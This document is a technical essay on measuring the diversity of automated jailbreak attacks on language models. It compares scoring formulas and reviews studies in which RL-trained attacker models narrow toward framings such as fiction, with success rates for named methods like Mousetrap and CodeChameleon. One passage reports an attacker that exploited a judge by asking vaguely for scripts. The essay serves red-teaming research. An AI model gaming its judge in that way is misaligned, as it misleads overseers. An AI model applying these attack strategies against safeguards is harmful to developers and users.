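An attacker model that achieves 90% of its goals with a single trick has found only one weakness, so many red-teaming papers report a diversity score alongside the success rate. Attacks that a language model writes freely usually score higher on diversity than attacks built from templates. But the papers use different formulas, and the common ones combine how much the attacks differ in what they ask for with how much they differ in how they try to get it. A tester would want to know these separately.

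### Four kinds of score

The simplest scores compare wording. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is roughly the share of a text's words and phrases that also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU applies it within a single set, comparing each prompt with the others. Subtracting the average from 1 gives a score that rises with diversity:

word diversity = 1 − (1/n) Σ BLEU(xᵢ, the other prompts)

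Here n is the number of prompts and xᵢ is one of them. Suppose a target model must not name purple or orange, and BLEU counts single words only. "Name the colour of this robe" and "State the shade of that gown" share two of their six words, so their diversity score is 0.67, although they make the same request. "Name the colour of this carrot" shares five of its six words with the robe prompt, so the score is 0.17, although the colour sought has changed from purple to orange.

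Mean pairwise embedding distance compares meanings instead of words. It averages the embedding distance d over all pairs of prompts:

mean distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs

The robe and gown prompts would probably be close together on this measure. But an average can hide repetition. If a set contains 50 copies of one prompt and 50 copies of an unrelated one, about half of the pairs have a distance of 0 and the rest have a distance of 1, so the mean is 0.51. A set of 100 prompts that all lie 0.5 apart has a slightly lower mean, 0.50, although it contains no copies.

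The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, handles this case better. It estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all prompts, with 1 for each prompt's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how many independent directions the prompts spread over, gives:

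Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all n prompts are identical, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0. It is n if all the prompts are unrelated, because every eigenvalue is 1/n. With cosine similarity, the set containing 50 copies of each of two prompts scores 2, while the set without copies scores about 19. The score depends on the embedding model, and because its maximum is n, it can't be compared between sets of different sizes without an adjustment.

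A tester can also have a judge label each prompt's strategy and count the different labels. A plain count treats a strategy used once like one used a hundred times, so it helps to weight the strategies by their shares pₛ of the prompts:

effective number of strategies = exp(−Σ pₛ ln pₛ)

If 97 of 100 prompts are role plays and the other three each use a different strategy, the plain count is 4 but the effective number is 1.2. This score is the only one of the four that measures strategies directly. Its weakness is that it depends on a list of strategy labels, and researchers disagree about where one strategy ends and the next begins.

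### What the scores miss

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Tevet and Berant separate content diversity, or differences in meaning, from form diversity, or differences in how that meaning is expressed. A set of answers can vary greatly in form while all conveying the same message, so a high word-diversity score is weak evidence of varied content. Answers that differ in content almost always differ in wording too.

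For attack prompts, a low diversity score can mislead as well. The request may be a single sentence in a long template, so a hundred prompts with different goals can share nearly all their words. Strategies also don't fit obviously into the division between content and form. Asking for purple through a weaver instead of a painter changes the content but not the strategy. Putting each letter of the answer on its own line changes little except the form, but many researchers would call that a new strategy.

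*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), a study of sentences that models write about everyday situations, found little agreement between measures of form and measures of content. The content measures were more reliable, but a random collection of sentences could still score high on them, so the paper advises against measuring diversity without also measuring quality. The same problem arises in red teaming. Diao and colleagues found that many of AutoRed's low-scoring prompts contained nothing likely to produce a harmful answer. One came from a nostalgic fan of Superman films who wanted to learn from the villain's strategies. A large set of harmless questions from different people would have a high mean distance but would be useless as a test.

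The choice of measure can also change how large a difference looks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, trained small attacker models based on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and scored their successful prompts in several ways. They compared their method with curiosity-driven red teaming, an earlier method that rewards an attacker for writing prompts unlike its previous ones. The figures below are for versions with similar success rates, about 69% of prompts:

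| Measure | Curiosity-driven | DiveR-CT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus self-BLEU | 0.802 | 0.834 | +4% |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.363 | 0.391 | +8% |
| Vendi score, embeddings | 0.084 | 0.123 | +46% |
| Vendi score, word sequences | 0.559 | 0.964 | +72% |
| Share of distinct three-word sequences | 0.673 | 0.648 | −4% |

The Vendi scores are below 1, presumably because the researchers divided them by the number of prompts. Depending on the row, DiveR-CT is much more diverse, slightly more diverse or slightly less diverse. The last difference is small and could be due to chance, since each figure is an average of three runs, but it doesn't fit the paper's claim that DiveR-CT consistently did better on this kind of measure.

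Zhao and colleagues observed in practice that an attacker rewarded for its average distance from all earlier prompts can find an unusual prompt and keep repeating it, because the prompt stays far from most of the others. They therefore rewarded distance from the 16 most similar earlier prompts. Switching their method back to the average raised the mean distance from 0.391 to 0.411 but lowered the other three main diversity scores. With three runs, the rise could be chance, but the overall pattern is what one would expect when a method optimizes the same quantity used to score it.

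### AutoRed against seed-based methods

Diao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between free-form prompts and prompts built from seeds or templates. They embedded every set with the same small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and averaged the distances between prompts:

| Prompt set | Prompts in set | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 820 | 0.83 |
| AutoRed-Medium | 6,342 | 0.80 |
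| ReNeLLM | 2,000 | 0.67 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7,700 | 0.65 |
| AutoDAN | 520 | 0.50 |
| GCG | 520 | 0.47 |
| CodeChameleon | 820 | 0.29 |

The researchers published a formula that averages over pairs but did not specify how they chose the pairs. GPTFuzzer's set alone has almost 30 million pairs, so they may have used a sample. Sampling is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.83 and 0.29, so AutoRed's texts clearly differ from each other more than CodeChameleon's do.

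Diao and colleagues attribute the low scores to templates and fixed patterns of alteration, which produce texts that look different but mean much the same. CodeChameleon's low score has another plausible cause. An embedding model can capture the meaning of the decryption instructions, which hardly change between prompts, but it probably captures little of the encrypted request, where the goals differ. The set could therefore cover hundreds of different harmful requests and still score 0.29.

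AutoRed's personas have the opposite effect. In one published example, a government official's question about the energy sector, the persona takes up 16 of the 26 words. Prompts from a dog owner and a satellite engineer will be far apart in almost any embedding, whatever they ask. The researchers could check how much this matters by recalculating the distances for the questions alone. They could also report the distances among the bare requests that the older methods started from. If those requests were already 0.6 or 0.7 apart, ReNeLLM's 0.67 would mostly reflect how varied its starting requests were.

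### OpenRT's comparison of many attacks

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, compared a much larger group of attacks. OpenRT is an open-source toolkit with 37 attack methods, some of which use images. It runs them all on the same list of harmful requests from HarmBench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker model wherever a method needs one and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The researchers define diversity as the mean pairwise embedding distance between successful prompts, which is the second of the formulas above. They published diversity scores for attacks on one target, GPT-5.2. A selection follows, with success as a share of goals:

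| Attack | How it produces prompts | Diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | Several agents evolve code that builds attacks | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| X-Teaming | Cooperating agents plan a conversation | 0.795 | 75.5% |
| PAIR | A model refines its own prompt | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| TreeAttack | Tree search over prompts | Above 0.70 | 11.0% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search | 0.599 | 2.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutation of templates | 0.528 | 11.0% |
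| Mousetrap | Nested logic and obfuscation | 0.174 | 97.5% |
| CipherChat | Encryption | 0.055 | 14.5% |

Attacks in which language models rewrite most of the text scored highest, followed by attacks that search over altered prompts and then by fixed transformations. These results broadly agree with AutoRed's and come from tests on a newer model with a shared list of goals.

However, the two papers disagree about whether GPTFuzzer or AutoDAN produces more diverse prompts. Diao and colleagues scored GPTFuzzer higher, at 0.65 against 0.50, while OpenRT scored AutoDAN higher, at 0.60 against 0.53. OpenRT's success rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that it used 200 goals. AutoDAN's 2.0% success rate would then mean four successful prompts, compared with 22 for GPTFuzzer. Four prompts form only six pairs to compare, which is too few to rank the two methods. The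 papers may also have used different embedding models, since OpenRT names one for attacks that need to compare meanings but doesn't specify whether it also produced the diversity scores.

Wang and colleagues point out that diversity and success don't always go together. Mousetrap succeeded on nearly every goal with very similar prompts, while TreeAttack's prompts were varied but mostly failed. One score therefore can't substitute for the other, but these examples are among the clearest exceptions to a weak tendency for more diverse attacks to succeed more often. The five attacks with the highest published diversity scores all succeeded on more than 30% of goals, and none of the attacks with moderate scores did. Across the 17 attacks for which the paper gives a diversity figure or range, the rank correlation between diversity and success is roughly 0.4, which could be chance with so few methods.

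A low diversity score isn't necessarily a fault either. Mousetrap's results suggest that one approach defeats GPT-5.2's refusals for almost any request, which the model's developer would urgently want to know. Wang and colleagues recommend using varied attacks to discover weaknesses and uniform attacks to exploit known weaknesses.

The OpenRT score also compares only successful prompts with different goals, because each method returns one result per request. It therefore can't show whether a method can achieve one goal in several ways. It mostly reflects how much of the text stays fixed while the requests change. A method that submitted the 200 requests unchanged would have no strategy, but its prompts would still differ as much as the requests do. Publishing the distance among the unaltered requests would give readers a baseline for every other score.

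### Two scores for Rainbow Teaming

The point of Rainbow Teaming's grid is to produce varied attacks. Yet in OpenRT the method scored below 0.001, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it wrote virtually identical prompts for different requests. Dang and colleagues, testing it as a baseline for RainbowPlus, gave it between 0.83 and 0.85. Nearly everything about the two measurements was different:

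| | RainbowPlus paper | OpenRT |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | One minus self-BLEU, single words | Mean embedding distance |
| Prompts compared | One per grid cell | Successful prompts only |
| Goals | Broad risk categories | Listed HarmBench requests |
| Attacker model | Qwen2.5 3B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Targets | Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | GPT-5.2 |

The two teams must have measured very different sets of prompts. The formulas alone can't explain the gap, because nearly identical prompts would score near zero on both. In OpenRT, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 0.5% of goals, which would be a single prompt if there were 200 goals. One prompt has no pairs, so the formula would divide by zero, and a program might well report the result as 0.

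This explanation doesn't fit all the published figures. HADES, an attack that uses images, has a diversity score of 0.604 although it never succeeded on GPT-5.2, so at least one score can't come from the printed formula and the published success rates. Two other image attacks, CS-DJ and JOOD, also scored below 0.001, although they succeeded on 15% and 65% of goals. Their scores may be low because their text stays the same while the image changes, but that wouldn't explain Rainbow Teaming's score. That score may instead be low because OpenRT's version of the method behaves differently from the original. Wang and colleagues list it among attacks that use several agents and several messages, whereas the original stores single prompts.

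OpenRT's own data could probably show whether its version of Rainbow Teaming produces repetitive prompts. That version succeeded on 73.5% of goals against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would be 147 prompts. A mean distance near zero between those prompts as well would confirm the repetition. Until someone checks, the OpenRT score is no reason to doubt that the original method produces varied wording.

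The score of about 0.84 also has problems. Dang and colleagues reported nearly the same figure for Rainbow Teaming and RainbowPlus on three of the four targets. On the fourth, Gemma 2 9B, RainbowPlus averaged 0.79 and varied a good deal between seed datasets. The scores are similar partly because both methods discard rewrites that share too many words with the prompt they came from. A set of prompts can pass that filter while repeating the same idea in different words, as the robe and gown prompts do.

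Dang and colleagues also plotted embeddings of the prompts in two dimensions to support the claim that RainbowPlus explores more. The prompts from RainbowPlus cover a wider area, but RainbowPlus stored about 100 times as many prompts as Rainbow Teaming. If the plot includes them all, they would be expected to spread further even if both methods wrote the same kinds of prompt, because a larger sample usually contains more extreme examples.

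### Varied goals and varied strategies

Goals can distort a diversity score. In an invented example, two methods each write eight attacks. Set A covers four forbidden colours, with two nearly identical attacks on each. Set B covers only two colours, but has four rather different attacks on each.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 4 | 2 |
| Attacks per goal | 2 | 4 |
| Distance between attacks on the same goal | 0.1 | 0.4 |
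| Distance between attacks on different goals | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pairs with the same goal | 4 of 28 | 12 of 28 |

The usual score pools all 28 pairs:

Set A: (4 × 0.1 + 24 × 0.7) / 28 = 0.61

Set B: (12 × 0.4 + 16 × 0.6) / 28 = 0.51

Set A wins, although the attacks on any one goal vary four times as much in set B. In general, if w is the share of pairs that have the same goal:

pooled mean = w × same-goal distance + (1 − w) × different-goal distance

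A method can raise its score by adding goals, without using any new way of attacking, because more goals lower w and give more weight to the larger distances.

Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. The Vendi score, with similarity defined as one minus distance, is 4.3 for set A and 4.5 for set B, which reverses the ranking. But if the distance between goals in set A were 0.8 instead of 0.7, its Vendi score would rise to 4.6 and set A would rank higher again, even though the attacks on each goal would be no more varied.

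In AutoRed, the goal changes with the persona, so nearly every pair of prompts has different goals and w is close to 0. The mean distance of 0.83 therefore measures how much the subjects and personas differ. It supports the claim that free-form generation reaches requests that a fixed list would omit. But it is almost uninformative about how much the strategies differ. The prompts all share the same form, which suggests that their strategies vary much less.

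The older methods' scores are no better as measures of strategy. CodeChameleon's 0.29 and CipherChat's 0.055 come from sets in which the goals vary but the surrounding text barely does. Their low scores probably do reflect a narrow range of strategies, but we know that from the methods' design, without an embedding model. For ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer, which can alter the surrounding text considerably, a pooled mean does not show how much of the variety comes from the list of requests.

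### A measurement that would settle the question

To compare the variety of strategies, researchers need several successful prompts for the same goal. They could take 100 goals from an existing benchmark and let each method work on every goal until it had ten successes, with the same target model, judge and limit on attempts. They would then average the distances within each goal and never compare prompts across goals:

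same-goal diversity = (1/G) Σ (mean distance among the ten prompts for goal g)

G is the number of goals. If any method produced fewer than ten successes for a goal, the comparison would have to exclude that goal for every method. The paper should report how many goals each method fell short on, because otherwise a method that succeeds only on easy goals could appear to be the most diverse.

The distances would also need reference points. For each goal, the researchers could add ten paraphrases of a single attack and ten attacks that experienced red teamers wrote using deliberately different strategies. An embedding model that can't separate these two groups is unsuitable for the comparison. If the groups do separate, their scores would show whether a score of 0.4, for example, is closer to paraphrasing or to real variety.

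People who don't know which method wrote each prompt should then label each prompt's strategy, using a scheme fixed in advance. With ten prompts per goal, the effective number of strategies would lie between 1 and 10. Labelling the same prompts under a second scheme would show whether the ranking depends on how finely the researchers divide strategies. GPT-Red and Jailbreak-Zero could represent free-form generation, as in a fair test of success rates.

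Measuring the variety of goals requires a separate test. Researchers could use the policy-based comparison proposed earlier for success rates, give each method the same number of attempts, and have the raters also count the distinct harmful requests among each method's successes.

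## Whether training for success makes attacks more alike

A diversity score usually describes a finished set of attacks, but when an attacker model learns from its own results, the variety of its attacks can change with every update. Several research teams have seen it decrease. The model can still write anything, but its training may not reward it for varying its attacks.

Suppose the reward is success alone. Reinforcement learning then pushes the attacker to maximize its expected reward:

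expected reward = Σ p(x) s(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and s(x) is the probability that x succeeds. The sum is largest when the attacker always writes the prompt with the highest s(x). If several prompts are equally good, any mixture of them earns the same reward, so the formula does not favour keeping them all.

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of prompts for one goal, and the program compares each prompt's reward rᵢ with the group's mean r̄, scaled by the standard deviation σ:

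Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

The update makes prompts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts to make the target say "purple", and two succeed, both about a painter. Each painter prompt gets an A of about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. One of the failures may have been a claim of need that would have worked on a second try, but the update still makes it less likely. The next group contains more painter prompts, which gives that kind of prompt more chances to succeed.

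A small advantage is enough to start this process. Suppose role plays succeed 60% of the time and claims of need 50%, and each update changes their shares in proportion to their successes. Starting from equal shares, role plays make up 90% of the attacks after 12 updates and 99% after 24. Real updates don't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how an attacker can abandon a strategy that still works half the time. In an early case, the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained used the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions.

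### Rewards for novelty

In 2024, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues proposed curiosity-driven red teaming, which rewards the attacker for novelty as well as success. In simplified form, a prompt x earns:

reward = s + λ₁ N₁(x) + λ₂ N₂(x)

Here, s is the judge's score for the target's answer. N₁ is higher when the wording of x is less like that of the attacker's earlier prompts, and N₂ is higher when its meaning is less like theirs. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on these two terms. The tenth painter prompt gets a lower reward than the first, which pushes the attacker to try something else. Hong and colleagues reported that this method produced a wider range of prompts than earlier methods, with no loss of success.

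Adding the terms together lets the attacker trade one for another, however. With small weights, a reliable repeat can still earn more than a new prompt that works only sometimes. With large weights, an unusual failure can earn more than either. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on DiveR-CT, therefore made success a constraint:

maximize average novelty, subject to average success ≥ c

Once the attacker reaches the threshold c, further success earns it nothing, and it can only improve by writing more varied prompts.

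Zhao and colleagues' switch from the average distance to the 16 nearest earlier prompts matters most once the history is long. Suppose a prompt lies at a distance of 0.9 from each of 10,000 earlier prompts. After the attacker has repeated it 100 times, its average distance from the history is still 0.89. The DiveR-CT reward is instead:

novelty(x) = (1/16) Σ d(x, x′), summed over the 16 nearest x′

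This reward is zero after 16 repeats. DiveR-CT scored higher than curiosity-driven red teaming on most diversity measures, but the attackers were based on GPT-2, so the scores are weak evidence about how either reward would work with a current model.

### Choosing the goals first

An attacker can earn a novelty reward by changing its goal instead of its strategy. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) separated goals from strategies in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they had a language model produce a long list of goals, either by extending a few examples or by rewriting requests from an existing dataset. Each goal came with an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge, such as whether the answer mentions winning a car.

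For prompt injections, the success reward is the probability that the judge answers yes to a question based on the criterion. For unsafe content, it also includes a score M from OpenAI's moderation model:

success reward = 0.5 × P(yes) + 0.5 × M

If the assigned goal was "orange", an attack that made the target say "purple" didn't meet the criterion, so the attacker couldn't concentrate on the easiest goal. It also earned a reward for staying close to an example attack for its assigned goal.

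This approach scored well on the usual diversity measures, but when Beutel and colleagues looked at the attacks, they found that the attacker often relied on a small set of tactics. Their finding supports the objection that a pooled score mostly measures the variety of goals.

Their remedy was to have the attacker make a series of attempts x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let it see the earlier ones. The reward for attempt xₜ depends on its success and on how much it differs from x₁ to xₜ₋₁. They designed the measure of difference to respond to style and tactics. The method depends on whether this measure distinguishes a new tactic from a new description of an old one. If it does, replacing a painter with a weaver adds little to the reward, while switching to an eye test adds more. They reported highly effective attacks that were considerably more diverse than those of earlier general methods, both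 for prompt injection and for unsafe content.

### A small loss and an unstable remedy

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, April 2026) reported a large gain in success with only a slight loss of diversity. The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attack other models. Their best attacker had an average success rate of 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. On goals left out of training, which were scored by a different kind of judge, the rate rose only from 20.87% to 29.35%.

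Diversity was measured by comparing successful attacks on the same goal. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones tended to write more diverse attacks.

The instructions probably explain why the loss of variety was so small. For each broad goal, a larger model had listed specific examples and ways to disguise the request, and each instruction to the attacker included one example and one disguise. The attacker tended to use what it was given, so it didn't have to find its own variety. In earlier experiments with a single goal and no such lists, the attacks were typically simpler and more often exploited the judge. One judge counted any code as malware, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script.

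Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a diversity term to the reward. In one setting, the term slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised success on new goals, and the successful attacks were more diverse than even the untrained model's. In the setting that had worked best without the term, adding it made training collapse, and success rates were very low. They gave success and diversity equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other weights, so better tuning might have prevented the collapse.

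By the definitions used here, their term rewards novelty, and any gain in diversity is a side effect. It compares each new attack with a fixed set written by the untrained model, not with the attacker's own recent output, so an attacker could satisfy it by finding one prompt unlike anything in that set and repeating it.

### More targets instead of a new reward

Wallace and colleagues dealt with narrowing by training GPT-Red against many targets instead of one. They wanted an attacker that could produce several types of attack even for the same goal, partly to avoid needing many specialized attackers.

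An attack that exploits a quirk of one target will often fail on the others, so the attacker has to learn to probe for each one's weaknesses. This should work well when the targets have different weaknesses, but if one strategy defeats all of them, the reward still favours that strategy, at least until the targets learn to resist it.

### Why more random wording doesn't help

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely an attacker whose prompts became more alike. Its method, AdvGRPO, trains attackers with GRPO and can train the target at the same time. Training raised the success rate of an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B, which wrote single prompts against GPT-4.1, from 23.3% to 79.1% of the goals in a held-out test set. But the trained attacker almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel.

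The researchers tried two remedies based on token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word fragment. One adds a bonus to the training objective when entropy falls too low. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), adjusts the weights of individual tokens to keep entropy steady. They trained three attackers that differed only in this respect and had each write eight attacks per goal:

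| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Success, share of attacks | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean distance within a goal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO hardly changed anything. The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacker write nonsense. The comparison leaves out the untrained attacker, so the figures don't measure how much variety the training had removed.

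With the bonus, the attacker also wrote about documentaries, training courses and consultancies. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard these as surface variations because each still places the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. Their judgement depends on how finely one divides strategies. Many classification schemes separate fiction from claims of professional need, and under those the bonus would have added at least one strategy.

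They conclude that the reward causes the collapse, because it favours any framing that works reliably and gives nothing extra for finding another. But part of the attacker's reward was for following its instructions, which named a strategy, and this could itself have made the attacks alike. They suggest varying the instructions during training but didn't try it.

### Attack diversity retention

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the first of two studies from November 2026, removed that complication. The attacker's instructions contained the goal but no strategy, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals and learned from the results. After every second attacker update, the target learned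 to refuse a sample of the successful attacks.

Tava measured narrowing by attack diversity retention (ADR), the share of the original variety that remains after u updates:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0), summed over goals b

Here d_b(u) is the mean embedding distance between the attacks on goal b after u updates, and d_b(0) is that distance for the untrained attacker. If the distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 for one goal and from 0.3 to 0.2 for another, ADR is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. ADR uses only distances between attacks on the same goal, so a longer list of goals can't inflate it.

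After 24 updates, three runs gave similar results on 26 goals that the attacker hadn't trained on. Success is the share of those goals for which the first attack worked on the original, untrained target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Growth in attack length | 1.89 times | 1.16 times | 2.07 times |
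| Fiction and hypotheticals, share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their original diversity while becoming far more successful. In two of the runs, however, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original value within two updates. A researcher who stopped early could have concluded that training makes attacks more diverse.

Part of the decline occurred because the attacks became longer during training, and longer texts tend to lie closer together in the embedding. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final ADR values by 0.07 to 0.09, which still leaves a loss of about 30%. Length is also unlikely to be the main cause because the attacks in the second run grew by only 16% and lost just as much variety.

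The mix of strategy labels changed less uniformly. Across the runs, the share of successes that used fiction or hypotheticals rose from 14.4% in the first three rounds of training to 63.2% in the last three. In the third run, however, four strategies each accounted for at least 17% of successes at the end, although ADR had fallen as far as in the other runs. Attacks can evidently become more alike within each strategy without one strategy dominating. The labels are rough because a program assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions.

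Tava ended the experiment after seeing that ADR had fallen clearly below 0.75, a threshold set in advance, in all three runs. Budget was a factor, but stopping in response to the results makes the margins of error look smaller than they are. The agreement between runs is still good evidence that narrowing occurs in this setting. The experiment reproduces AdvGRPO's result with a simpler reward, though not fully independently, since all the researchers involved work at Microsoft.

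### Six possible causes

A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compares three versions of the training to find out why the attacks became alike. In the first, the target learns as before, and in the second, it never changes. In the third, the target learns but the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates, is halved. The study measures success as the share of attacks that work on the original target.

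| | Target learns | Target fixed | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 iterations | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Success after 12 iterations | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| ADR after 24 iterations | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success after 24 iterations | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

A learning target appears to protect diversity after 12 iterations, but the difference has almost disappeared after 24. Tava concludes that a learning target delays narrowing by about six iterations without preventing it.

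Even the delay is uncertain, because each version ran only once. The first two versions had identical settings until the target's first update, yet their ADR values already differed by 0.16 at that point. In the three runs of the earlier study, where the target also learned, ADR after 12 iterations was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, so the new run's 0.891 was unusually high. The average of all four runs is 0.76. The fixed target's 0.496 is still well below that average, but the gap is 0.27 instead of 0.40.

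The smaller learning rate seems to have preserved variety partly by slowing the attacker's progress. After 12 iterations, that attacker had kept nearly all its original diversity, but only 16.3% of its attacks succeeded. By the time half of its attacks succeeded, they too had become less varied.

Tava considers six possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Tava's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns, so fewer kinds of attack still work | Attacks also narrow against a fixed target | Affects timing but isn't necessary |
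| Some attacks succeed more often regardless of training | Attacks most similar to an earlier success do better by 10 to 15 points | Present in every version, source unknown |
| The reward reinforces those attacks | Successes are more alike than attacks in general | Consistent with the records, not directly tested |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, perhaps a biased sample | The selected attacks resemble the rest | Ruled out |
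| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | Attacks narrow even when all updates are small | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The measure responds to something else, such as length | Adjusting for length raises the final ADR by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the decline |

The second and third causes would work together, as in the example of role plays and claims of need, and the records fit that example well. Near the end of training against the learning target, more than 80% of attacks in each iteration began with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, while the alternatives, which the attacker had largely stopped using, succeeded 52% of the time.

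Attacks on different goals also moved closer together, so the attacker was using much the same approach for every goal. A score based on wording would not have detected these changes. Apart from the opening, attacks on the same goal shared hardly any three-word sequences at any stage, and their average difference on that measure barely changed.

ADR also has a weakness, because it includes failed attacks. The untrained attackers almost always failed, so much of the variety lost in training may have been among prompts that never worked, which a developer wouldn't miss. The training records from the first study's three runs allow a rough check. The distance between successful attacks was 73% to 87% of the distance between all attacks at the start and 80% to 92% at the end, while the overall distance fell by about a third. Together, these figures suggest that the successful attacks also became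 roughly a quarter to a third less varied. The estimate is imprecise because the goals with enough successes at the start were not the same as those at the end, but it makes it unlikely that the attackers lost only useless variety.

The evidence that the reward caused the narrowing is weaker. If it did, strategies that were common among the successes should have become more common in the next iteration. In the three earlier runs, the correlation between a strategy's share of the successes and its subsequent increase was close to zero (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). In the new runs it was between 0.30 and 0.65, but with one run per version this could be chance. Tava also didn't measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely.

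The results also depend on the judge. The same classifier judged which attacks succeeded in both studies, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. If it tends to misclassify harmless fiction as harmful advice, the attackers may have converged on a weakness of the judge instead of the target. Both studies also used a single embedding model and small open models exchanging single messages. They are good evidence that attacks can quickly become more alike when only success is rewarded, but they don't establish how far this would happen with a much larger attacker like GPT-Red under the same reward.

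### Changing only the reward

To test the cause directly, researchers would have to change the reward and leave everything else as it was. Tava proposes either adding a term for differences between attacks or changing how credit is distributed within each group of 16. The second option could divide the credit for success among attacks that use the same strategy:

rᵢ = sᵢ / mᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if attack i succeeds and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the number of successful attacks in the group that share its strategy. If seven painter attacks and one eye-test attack succeed, each receives 1 under the ordinary reward. Under the divided reward, each painter attack receives 1/7 and the eye-test attack receives 1, so a rare success affects the attacker's training more than a common one.

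If attackers with the divided reward kept most of their variety and succeeded as often as the others, developers would have a remedy. But this wouldn't prove that the ordinary reward had caused the loss of variety, because a strong enough push towards variety could offset a different cause. A third version could shuffle the successes at random within each group, so that the attacker received the same number of rewards but they no longer depended on which attacks had worked. If the attacks stayed varied with shuffled rewards and narrowed with real ones, rewarding success would be the cause. If they narrowed equally in both, the repeated updates would be the more likely explanation.

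Each version would need several runs, since two runs with identical settings can differ by 0.16 after only two iterations. The researchers should compare the versions at equal success rates as well as after equal numbers of updates, because an attacker that has learned little will not have narrowed its range of attacks much. They should also have people check the judge's decisions and repeat the diversity measurements with a second embedding model. They could also record the attacker's probability of producing each attack in a fixed set before and after each update, which would show directly whether it becomes more likely to repeat attacks that have just worked.

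## How to tell a new attack from a paraphrase

An attacker model can write varied attacks throughout training without writing any that testers haven't seen before. Anyone who calls an attack new has to specify which known attacks they compared it with and use a test that can tell a new strategy from a reworded old one. Researchers have tested for novelty by measuring an attack's distance from known attacks, asking language models to judge, sorting attacks into taxonomies, and checking whether defences built for known attacks still work.

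### New compared with what

A search program compares each attack with the others in the current run, so that it doesn't waste its budget on repeats. The designer of an attack method compares the attacks with the method's seeds to see what the method has added. A researcher who announces a discovery compares it with the published literature. For the developer of the target model, the most useful comparison is with the attacks that the model's defences already cover.

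The same attack can be new in one of these senses and old in another. Suppose a tester wants the target to say "purple" and starts the run with two seeds, a role play and a published cipher:

| Attack | New to the run | New to the seeds | New to the literature | New to the defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first eye-test claim in the run | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The cipher, which the developer never trained against | No | No | No | Yes |
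| The 500th version of the invented-planet trick | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The first use of a trick that the developer has already fixed in secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The cipher is old in three senses, but the developer urgently needs to know about it. The trick that was secretly fixed would count as a discovery in a paper, although it no longer works on this model. An attack stops being new once it is published, so researchers should also date their reference set and keep a copy.

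### Distance from known attacks

The simplest test embeds an attack x and finds the closest text k in the reference set K:

novelty(x) = smallest d(x, k) for any k in K

An attack counts as new if its distance from earlier attacks exceeds a threshold. If that distance is an average over the earlier attacks, an exact copy of one of them could still count as new, as with the novelty rewards for attacker models.

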